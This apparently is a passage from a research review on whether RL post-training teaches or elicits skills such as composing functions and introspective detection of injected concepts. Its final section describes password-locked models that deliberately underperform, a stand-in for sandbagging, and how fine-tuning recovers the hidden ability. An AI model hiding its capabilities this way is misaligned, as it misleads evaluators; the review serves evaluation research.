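The researchers then divided the functions into two groups. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on questions that chained two functions from the first group, rewarding it only when the final string was correct. The test questions chained functions from the second group, which the model knew but had never practised chaining. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had trained only on chains of two.

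Practice on single functions didn't have this effect. It raised accuracy to about 90% for one function, but accuracy stayed below 25% for two and near zero for three or more. If the functions themselves were the only difficulty, the model would have gotten two in a row right about 81% of the time (90% of 90%), so it lacked a reliable way to chain them.

Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the two-function questions also did much worse than reinforcement learning. It reached 15% on chains of two, compared with 64%, and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. One possible reason is that this method discards wrong answers, while reinforcement learning uses them too. Akgül and colleagues similarly got about half the gain when they trained only on correct solutions.

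The model's mistakes changed too. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of its answers to three-function questions ignored the chain, and over a third misread how the functions were nested. Afterwards, no answer ignored the chain, and most of the remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

Practice at chaining functions also helped with a different task. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. Yuan and colleagues took a model that had learned basic Countdown skills and gave it reinforcement learning only on the string functions. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had practised chaining functions but had not learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

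*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. Each of its training problems joins two ordinary problems, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters did better on chains of three problems after training on these pairs than after training on single problems. Scores were 69% compared with 40% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% compared with 58% for the 30-billion-parameter model. However, the models trained on single problems already solved many of the chains, so this is evidence that training on pairs made composition more reliable, but weaker evidence that it created the skill.

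Some combinations are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked a model's Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. The model learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. It also learned to use larger sets of numbers and new expression shapes, but it kept struggling with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), possibly because a model writing from left to right has to choose the first number before it has worked out the rest.

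Yuan and colleagues' model could learn only from chains of two functions that it already solved some of the time, because the researchers discarded any training question that it failed on all 16 attempts. Llama had also probably read a great deal of code with nested functions in pretraining. The first stage of the experiment contained only single-function questions, which may have taught the model to stop after one function. If so, reinforcement learning was partly removing that habit. The longer chains are better evidence of a new skill, because the model almost never solved them beforehand.

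### What a gap at large k can prove

The base model often catches up with the trained one when it gets enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues saw the same on questions with one or two functions, but on longer chains the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. With five functions, it led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed new skills because they used problems that base models could already solve, so there was little need for training to build new ones.

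A lead that grows with k doesn't prove that the skill was absent before training. Suppose a base model solves each problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, and the trained model solves each one 4% of the time. The trained model leads by about 4 points at k = 1 and 97 points at k = 100, but at k = 100,000 both models solve nearly everything. A tester who stopped at a few hundred attempts would see the lead widen but not close, even though training had only made a rare success more common.

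Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used pass@k to compare models trained in different ways. They wrote biographies of invented people and asked questions that combine a fact from the prompt with a fact from training. For example, they asked for the occupation of a newspaper chief editor's business partner. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall from training who her business partner is.

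The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the two component skills separately: recalling facts from training and using facts in the prompt. They fine-tuned another copy directly on the combined questions. Before reinforcement learning, the two models scored as follows:

| Fine-tuned on | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Relations missing from the training questions |
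|---|---|---|---|
| The two component skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| The combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

A relation is a link such as "business partner of". Both models then received the same reinforcement learning on combined questions. The model that had learned the components improved greatly, and it stayed ahead of its version from before reinforcement learning up to k = 512. For the model trained directly on combined questions, the scores before and after reinforcement learning were equal by k = 32. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new combined skills only when the model already has the component skills, and otherwise just amplifies existing abilities.

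The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is fairly good. Reinforcement learning didn't generalise well when the model had been fine-tuned on only one of the two component skills. Among questions that the component-trained model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, the first error also moved from about 19% of the way through the solution to 72%. Errors in using the prompt fell from 86% to 30% of all errors, and most of the rest were failures to recall a fact.

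The comparison provides less clear evidence about what happens when a model lacks the component skills. The model whose curves converged had already learned the combined task and scored 90% on its familiar version, so reinforcement learning had much less to add there. Its weakness on unfamiliar relations doesn't establish that it lacked the component skills. Its curves may have converged because fine-tuning had already taught it the solutions.

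The component-trained model could also combine facts to some extent before reinforcement learning, answering roughly a quarter to a third of the combined questions. Training on as few as 50 combined examples improved it significantly, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. That looks more like eliciting a nearly ready skill than building one from nothing, although the gap at k = 512 suggests that training eventually did more than elicit it.

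### Two results on composition from scratch

In another experiment, knowing the component skills wasn't enough. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, where counting past 10 starts again at 0. Symbols such as "e7" stood for the numbers and changed from problem to problem. In some problems, the model had to find the result of several operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

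The researchers also made problems with several parts, each using the answer to the one before. For example, the model might have to solve 5x = 5, which gives x = 1, and then use that answer to solve x + y = 1, which gives y = 0. Supervised fine-tuning included two-part problems for one version of the model and only ordinary problems for the other. Both versions then received reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version fine-tuned on two-part problems improved substantially, but the other didn't improve at all.

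Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but can't teach it from scratch, and acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Supervised examples | The model's own reasoning about single functions | Fixed solution templates for arithmetic |
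| Parts per problem in reinforcement learning | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Attempts per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Training problems in reinforcement learning | 50,000 | 1,024 |

The number of parts in each problem is probably the most important difference. Suppose a model correctly passes an answer from one part to the next 20% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It solves a two-part problem 20% of the time, so 16 attempts include at least one success in about 97% of cases. A five-part problem has four such links, so the model solves it only 0.16% of the time, and eight attempts include a success in about 1% of cases. Reinforcement learning then has almost nothing to reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' two-part examples may have made the first successes common enough for learning to begin.

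The form of the supervised training could also matter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model trained for 20 passes on 2,048 templated solutions, which may have made it less likely to try anything else. Yuan and colleagues' model trained for only two passes on reasoning it had written itself. Researchers could test this by giving the arithmetic model reinforcement learning on two-part problems without first showing it any solved ones. If it learned to solve them, the two studies wouldn't really conflict.

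Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar limit with solution methods. They taught some versions of the model to work forwards from the start of a problem, others to work backwards from the end, and others to use either method at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the versions that knew both methods learned which one suited each kind of problem, and their average score rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The forward-only versions rose only from 57.0% to 58.3%. The backward-only versions rose from 24.5% to 50.8%, with all the gain on problems that suit working backwards. Reinforcement learning improved the methods a model already had, but no version taught only one method discovered the other.

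### Practising parts and practising whole tasks

If composition were easy to elicit, a model trained on individual skills should also be able to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on lists and other data structures. A single-skill problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might start with [1, 2, 4, 3] and ask the model to delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

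Qwen3-4B-Instruct received the same number of training steps on either single-skill or composed problems. Single-skill training usually improved the single skills, but it helped only slightly on tasks that repeated one operation and had little or no effect on tasks that switched between insertion and deletion. When a task split into branches whose results had to be combined, accuracy quickly fell to near zero as the problems got longer. Training on composed problems improved performance on composed tasks much more, and it generally maintained or improved the single skills.

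The researchers saw the same pattern with Llama and OLMo models on tasks that mixed insertion and deletion, and in a small test in which Qwen3 had to call software tools. Training Qwen3 on requests that needed one call didn't prepare it well for requests that needed several. Composed training produced only modest gains on tasks that also required a new skill.

He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-skill problems and T the number of steps in a composed task. If P is the probability that the model fails the composed task, then

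P ≤ C · ε

C measures how well the single-skill problems cover the situations that arise in the composed task. Each situation has a ratio, which is the sum of its probabilities of arising at each of the T steps, given that the model has made no mistake so far, divided by how often it appears in the single-skill problems. C is the largest of these ratios.

With perfectly matched practice, C equals T, so an error rate of 1% guarantees a failure rate of at most 20% on a 20-step task. But if one situation is ten times rarer during practice than in the task, C is at least 200. The formula's upper limit on the failure rate is then at least 200%, which guarantees nothing. A branching task may also require the model to choose between several possible next steps, which it never has to do in single-skill problems.

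Transfer from composed tasks to single skills is easier to explain. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that solves most composed tasks must get most first steps right. Both results concern worst-case guarantees, so they show why single-skill practice can fail to transfer but don't predict how badly it will fail.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested something similar in mathematics and reports that reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but that the gains mostly failed to carry over to problems that combined the skills. Yuan and colleagues reply that these training problems never rewarded the model for combining skills. That fits their own experiment, in which practice on single functions had little effect on chains. It also means that a failure to generalise from separate skills to combined ones is weak evidence of what reinforcement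 learning could do with composed problems.

### Problems that never earn a reward

Composed problems help only if the model sometimes solves them, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time, so the model would need about 125 groups, on average, to get one it could learn from.

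Developers have two main ways around this obstacle. They can train the model on easier problems, which may make success on harder ones more common, as it did when training on chains of two functions prepared Llama for chains of three. They can also show the model a few solutions that it couldn't find on its own.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined the two approaches. Each round of their method has three stages:

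1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem and note when the first correct one appears. Repeat this with three random seeds and average the results. Problems that usually need between 33 and 256 attempts are at the "frontier", and those not solved within 256 are "beyond" it.
2. Choose 10 of the easier frontier problems and 10 problems just beyond it. Fine-tune the model on solutions to these 20 problems written by a stronger teacher model.
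3. Use GRPO on a selected range of difficulty. The range has to include enough problems that the model can sometimes solve, as well as some near or beyond the frontier.

After each round, the researchers measure difficulty again, because problems that were out of reach may now be solvable. They ran three rounds on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas it fell 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

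The curriculum enlarged the set of problems the models could solve in 256 attempts. But the models also saw about 60 solutions from a teacher over the three rounds, so the gain didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. Comparing the curriculum with ordinary reinforcement learning can't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of choosing the right problems.

It is also unclear whether the teacher's solutions taught the models new methods. Sixty solutions are very little to learn competition mathematics from, and in earlier experiments just 29 solutions brought out much of a larger model's reasoning ability. The solutions may have helped the models use methods they already had but almost never produced under random sampling.

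### Predicting the gain from the base model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that researchers can't say what reinforcement learning does in general, because it depends on the model they start with. Qu proposes two measurements of the base model before training. One is how often it produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable k. The other is how well it performs each component skill when told which operation to carry out. The weakest component sets the score:

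c = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

Here q₁ to qₘ are the model's success rates on the m components. If the model succeeds at three components 95%, 90% and 20% of the time, c is 20%, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail.

If the base model has the component skills and often produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning should mainly make those solutions more frequent. If it has the components but almost never produces a whole solution, it has to learn to combine them, and may need solved examples before rewards can help. If it lacks some of the components, it probably needs other training first.

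Researchers can also give the model the first part of a correct solution and check whether it can finish. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time alone and 70% of the time when given the first two steps, it probably has trouble starting or organising the solution rather than carrying out the remaining steps. An ordinary test doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

Qu tested the framework on three small models and two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The test problems used two to four operations and always included both F and G. Qu made several versions of each model with different supervised training, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@64 on new problems before and after reinforcement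 learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
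| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

The experiment in the fourth row reproduced both of the conflicting results on composition. All three models had mastered F and G separately, but none solved a test problem in 64 attempts. Gemma then learned to combine the operations, as Yuan and colleagues' model did, while the two Qwen models learned nothing, as in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment.

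Gemma's training records help explain the difference. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those 6 only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. Yet after training, it answered 47.6% of the test problems correctly on the first try. Whether Gemma already had the skill depends on how many attempts one allows, the difficulty Li and Liu acknowledged in their definition.

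Qu gives no figure for how accurately the framework predicts results. A simple rule would be to expect improvement whenever pass@64 is above zero before reinforcement learning. This rule fits 17 of the 18 models in the table, all except Gemma in the fourth row. But that count was made after the results were known, and the rule doesn't predict how large the gain will be.

The second measurement did less well. The Qwen models in the fourth row performed both components almost perfectly but didn't improve. The models that had seen 300 mixed examples without separate practice on G did improve, although they scored around zero on G by itself. They could use G inside a longer solution, so testing G separately had missed a skill they had. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that measuring components improves the prediction.

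Component skills did make composition easier to teach. A hundred mixed examples had no effect on pass@64 in models that had practised only F, but raised it to between 7% and 63% in models that had also practised G. This supports Cheng and colleagues' advice to teach the components first, though some models also need a few solved examples of the whole task.

The starting point may matter in real pretraining too. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to intermediate pretraining checkpoints. This improved the model's scores both on the first try and when it was allowed more tries. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, by contrast, tended to concentrate the model's answers on fewer solutions.

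Qu's framework would be much harder to apply to ordinary mathematics or programming than to F and G. A problem can have several good solutions with different components, and researchers would have to decide how finely to divide each solution. They also have no principled way yet to separate high scores from low ones, and the gap between Gemma's test problems and its training problems shows that even a score of zero can be misleading.

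## Introspection, a capability that appears after preference training

Introspection here means a model's ability to report on its own internal state. One form first becomes reliable after preference training, although that training doesn't target it. Researchers have studied this ability in base models and at each later training stage, and have tried to bring it out with prompts and very small updates.

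### The concept-injection test

What a model writes about its own thoughts is poor evidence of introspection, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore planted a known state in a model and checked whether the model reported it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used this version of the test:

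1. Record the model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. The difference is a vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the vector to the activations at one layer. On control trials, add nothing.
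4. Have another language model classify the reply.

The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model claims to notice an injected thought. The same claim on a control trial is a false positive. A model that answers "yes" on 40% of injection trials and 40% of control trials hasn't detected anything, so the gap between the two rates matters more than either rate alone. Identification means correctly naming the injected concept.

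Identifying an injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than detecting that an injection occurred. Steering a model towards "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread" in reply to almost any question. But a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so the model needs some further step to answer "yes" when asked whether it detects one. For this reason, Macar and colleagues concentrate on detection.

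Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 each detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best layer and strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes no false positives in 100 control trials. In Lindsey's example, the model reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable because the models usually failed.

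### False reports before preference training

Macar and colleagues ran the test on Google's open model Gemma3-27B. The base model reported detecting a thought on 42.3% of control trials and 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials, so its answers did not distinguish between the two. The instruction-tuned version detected 38% of injections, averaged over 500 concepts, with no false positives.

Post-training therefore hardly changed how often the model answered "yes" after an injection, but it removed the "yes" answers on control trials. A researcher who plotted only the detection rate would see no new ability. The base model may have answered "yes" because that is a plausible way to continue a conversation about injected thoughts.

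Even the instruction-tuned model's performance varied widely by concept. It detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time, including "garlic" every time, and never detected 63 others, including "silk". After an injection of "irony", the model once denied having any injected thought and then compared the situation to being a character in a philosophical joke. The vector evidently influenced the reply even though the model didn't report it.

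Ai2 released checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage of post-training, which show more precisely when the change happens. The base model had many false positives, and supervised fine-tuning didn't help. The fine-tuned checkpoint claimed to detect a thought 11.5 percentage points more often on control trials than on injection trials. The DPO checkpoint was the first with almost no false positives and moderate detection, and its detection rate was 9.8 points above its false-positive rate.

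Macar and colleagues gave the base models the conversation as plain text, without solved examples. A few-shot prompt that included control trials with the answer "no" might have reduced the false positives.

### Which part of preference training matters

For each pair of answers, with a preferred and b rejected, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(a) − Δ(b)])

Δ is how much the logarithm of an answer's probability has risen since training began, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising Δ(a) to 5 and lowering Δ(b) to −5 reduces the loss to 0.31. Raising Δ(a) to 12 and Δ(b) to 2 would have the same effect, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers makes them more probable without comparing them to other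 answers.

Macar and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on OLMo's supervised checkpoint in several ways to find out which part of preference training matters. They used 5,000 pairs drawn at random from Ai2's general preference data.

| Training added to the supervised checkpoint | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (points) | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
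| Another loss that compares the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the starting model as a reference | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO with half the pairs swapped at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| DPO with every pair swapped | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The capability depends on training with the contrast between a better and a worse answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers had no benefit, while a different loss that kept the contrast worked as well as DPO. The direction of the contrast also matters. Randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers removed nearly all of the gap, and swapping every pair made the model worse than before. Applying DPO directly to the base model also worked, though the gap was smaller (8.4 points).

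The subject of the pairs mattered much less. When Macar and colleagues left out one kind of data at a time, such as code, mathematics or safety, the gap stayed between 8.3 and 14.2 points. When they trained on only one kind, the gap ranged from 3.8 points with safety data to 14.9 with multilingual data. Since safety data had the smallest effect, the model probably didn't learn the behaviour from a few examples in which an AI system denies having thoughts.

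DPO did not train the model directly on introspection, and the preference pairs contained no injections. The training either brought out an ability the model already had or created one as a side effect of teaching something else.

The result is also less general than it appears in the table. When the researchers applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best of three settings produced a gap of only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's instruction-tuned version. Google's post-training must include something else that helps. In OLMo, raising β to 0.5 removed the benefit. Macar and colleagues did not find out why contrastive training helps.

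Other forms of introspection may not need DPO. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can predict their own answers. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then became better at predicting its first word, although it had not been trained to make such predictions. This may require little self-knowledge, because the prediction question contains the original prompt, which could trigger the word the model had learned to associate with it.

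### A default answer of "no"

Macar and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside Gemma. They found features in the later layers, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No". The gates are most active when no vector is injected. An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes".

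Interventions support this account. When the researchers injected a concept but returned the main gates to their usual activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injection trials into control trials, the model reported detecting a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

In the base model, the most important gate responded much more weakly to injections. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training developed the gate mechanism and did not merely elicit an existing one. This is the best evidence that post-training built part of the ability. It is not quite as strong as the paper's abstract, which calls the circuit absent in base models, because the results describe the gate's response there as weaker. (The abstract also describes DPO as a way to elicit the capability.)

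The mechanism suggests how general preference training could have such a specific effect. A base model's activations may already react to an unusual vector, but the model may have no settled answer for that reaction to change. Preference training might then teach the model to give a firm "no" to strange questions about itself, and an injection would sometimes change that answer. Most of the detector would have existed before DPO, but its effect wouldn't have been visible in the model's answers. The nearly unchanged rate of "yes" after injections is consistent with this explanation, though the experiments don't establish it.

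### Signs that models underuse the ability

The evidence of a latent ability is much stronger in post-trained models. Removing the internal direction linked to refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The starting rate was low because the injection was weaker than in the earlier tests. Macar and colleagues found gains of varying size in four other models. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts during refusal training, and that this habit hides some successful detection.

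A less invasive experiment supports them. The researchers trained five instruction-tuned models on about 1,000 preference pairs that favoured answers affirming an internal state over answers denying it. Detection generally improved and false positives stayed near zero. Pairs that favoured an emotional style increased false positives as well as detection, and pairs that favoured cautious wording had no effect. None of the pairs contained injections, so they could not have taught the models to recognise one.

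Lindsey saw something similar in Claude. Some older public versions were reluctant to do these exercises, and versions of the same base models trained to avoid refusals did better.

A prompt can also help elicit introspection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed them before asking about the injection, so the model could use only the traces left in its stored activations. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The document was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't have learned from it which answer was right.

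Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also estimated what the model would answer if its processing stopped at each layer. The signal appeared at around layer 48 of 64. The difference between trials with and without an injection was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. The signal then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when the models denied any injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, before it fell in the late layers. Injection lowered this ratio on ordinary questions with the answer "no", so the vectors weren't simply pushing the models towards "yes".

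A readable signal alone would not show that a model can use it, but a prompt got Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to use the signal in its answer. It is less clear why the prompt worked. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless text helped more than the explanatory document. The document cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A tester who reused one model's best prompt on another model could easily miss the ability.

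### Elicitation or training with one vector

The largest improvement came from training a single vector that is added to Gemma's activations at one layer on every trial. Macar and colleagues trained it on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts. The target output was a sentence naming the injected concept on injection trials and a denial on control trials. On 100 concepts not used in training, the best vector raised detection by 75 percentage points and the rate of detecting and naming the concept by 55 points, still with no false positives.

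This is direct training if judged only by the procedure, because the model practised the exact task with the right answers thousands of times. The vector also has 5,376 trained numbers, far more than the 13 parameters that improved Qwen's mathematics. It could store about 10,000 bits, at around 2 bits per number.

The vector can do less than its size suggests, because it is the same on every trial and so can't itself distinguish an injection from a control. The frozen network has to do that. The model also succeeds on new concepts, which rules out a memorised list of the 400 training words. Macar and colleagues found that the vector left the most sensitive layers largely unchanged, and conclude that it mainly amplifies existing components and makes the model more assertive in its reports.

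With the trained vector, though, the most important gate played a much smaller role and later features contributed more, so the vector may have combined existing parts in a new way.

The vector probably elicited a mostly latent ability, but from a model that had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that the base model had the ability. Training the same kind of vector on the base model would test that better. Macar and colleagues also cite work in which LoRA fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5% on new concepts, but this is weaker evidence of elicitation because an adapter can store much more information than a single vector.

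### What the models might be detecting

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in small open models. Injections shifted answers towards "yes" on factual questions with the answer "no", such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, much as they did on the introspection question. Small models don't always behave this way. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random vectors, and it never reported an injection on control trials. Concept injections didn't increase "yes" answers to factual questions with the answer "no".

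Lederman and Mahowald found that their large models had little general bias towards "yes" but were biased towards it on questions that resembled the test. At one setting, Qwen3-235B said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also said "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections in another model as often as in itself. It detected injections in itself at a higher rate than all of these only at certain layers and strengths, so the evidence for introspection depends on those settings.

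Even there, the models rarely identified the injected concept. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9% at the best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. "Apple" made up 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is.

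Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence against this. When their model chose from a list of nine concepts, its choices carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept with the explanatory document, and 1.66 bits with the best prompt. With that prompt, it nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the injected vector could have made the right word more probable without the model recognising anything. This objection still applies when the model chooses from a list.

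Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether detection is introspection. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When they also offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything unusual, whether it comes from the prompt or from an injection.

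Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that noticing an internal change can count as introspection, as long as the report depends on the change and doesn't merely translate it into words. In their test, the prompt contains ten labelled words, the researchers inject a vector at one of them or at none, and the model has to give the label rather than answer yes or no. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Random vectors of the same size didn't produce this result.

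A general bias towards answering "yes" can't explain those results. However, the researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that worked best, so typical concepts would score lower. The models also reported an injection on 11% to 37% of trials without one. Zou and colleagues answer the objection about bias better than the one about anomalies, because a model could find the injection's position by noticing where something unusual had happened.

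This dispute affects what researchers should look for in earlier checkpoints. If the late ability is anomaly detection combined with a default answer of "no", its first signs would be internal reactions to unusual vectors. A base model could have those reactions long before it could describe an injected thought.

### Confidence reports before and after fine-tuning

A model's confidence in its own answers is an internal state that researchers don't have to inject. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, compared the model's stated confidence with its uncertainty between the answer options when it answered the question separately. The two already matched better than chance in the pretrained model. The match improved after instruction tuning and again after LoRA fine-tuning.

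The most useful result comes from a second task, in which the model either answered a question or delegated it. Fine-tuning on this choice also improved the model's stated confidence, even though the training labels covered only whether to answer or delegate. A shared internal signal therefore explains the improvement better than the model learning each kind of report separately. Interventions on directions related to certainty changed the reports but left answer accuracy largely intact.

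This ability therefore developed differently from the detection of injected thoughts. The pretrained model could already report its uncertainty to some extent, and later training made the reports more accurate. By contrast, Gemma's base model showed no sign of detecting injections under the prompt Macar and colleagues used.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that confidence training improved confidence reports on new subjects and answer formats, but transferred less well between different kinds of self-assessment. Training on several kinds together partly solved this. If one latent ability lay behind every kind of self-assessment, training on any one might have helped more with the rest.

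The choice of measure matters here as well. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always claims to know the answer will be right about itself 90% of the time, without any ability to recognise its mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) therefore used a measure from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model claims to know the answer when it is right, F is how often it does so when it is wrong, and z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero. An H of 80% and an F of 43% give a d′ of about 1.02.

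Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results on 90.7% of questions, but its d′ was only 0.68. Open models had low scores before training. After training, Qwen2.5-3B reached 1.02, the highest of any model in the study, although it answered far fewer questions correctly than the commercial models. Because it was trained on this kind of self-assessment, its score alone can't show how much of the ability it already had. Llama's above-chance reports before fine-tuning, and the transfer between its two tasks, are better evidence that some of the ability was present before training.

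## How reliably elicitation finds capabilities that are known to exist

When Gemma's base model fails to detect injected thoughts, it may lack the ability, or the elicitation method may be poor. To reduce this doubt, researchers test their methods on models whose abilities they already know, so that they can attribute any failure to the method.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) explains why it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability. The paper counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the capability, would lead the model to perform well. Nobody can try every such prompt, so there may always be an effective one that hasn't been found.

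### How many demonstrations restore a known ability

Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation on models that perform well when the prompt contains a password and about as badly as a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the researchers tried to reach that score without the password.

The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

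These results support the reasoning behind experiments with very small updates, since a single example can bring out an ability that is known to be present. But a need for hundreds of examples doesn't prove that training taught the skill, because the MMLU knowledge was already present and still took hundreds of examples to bring out.

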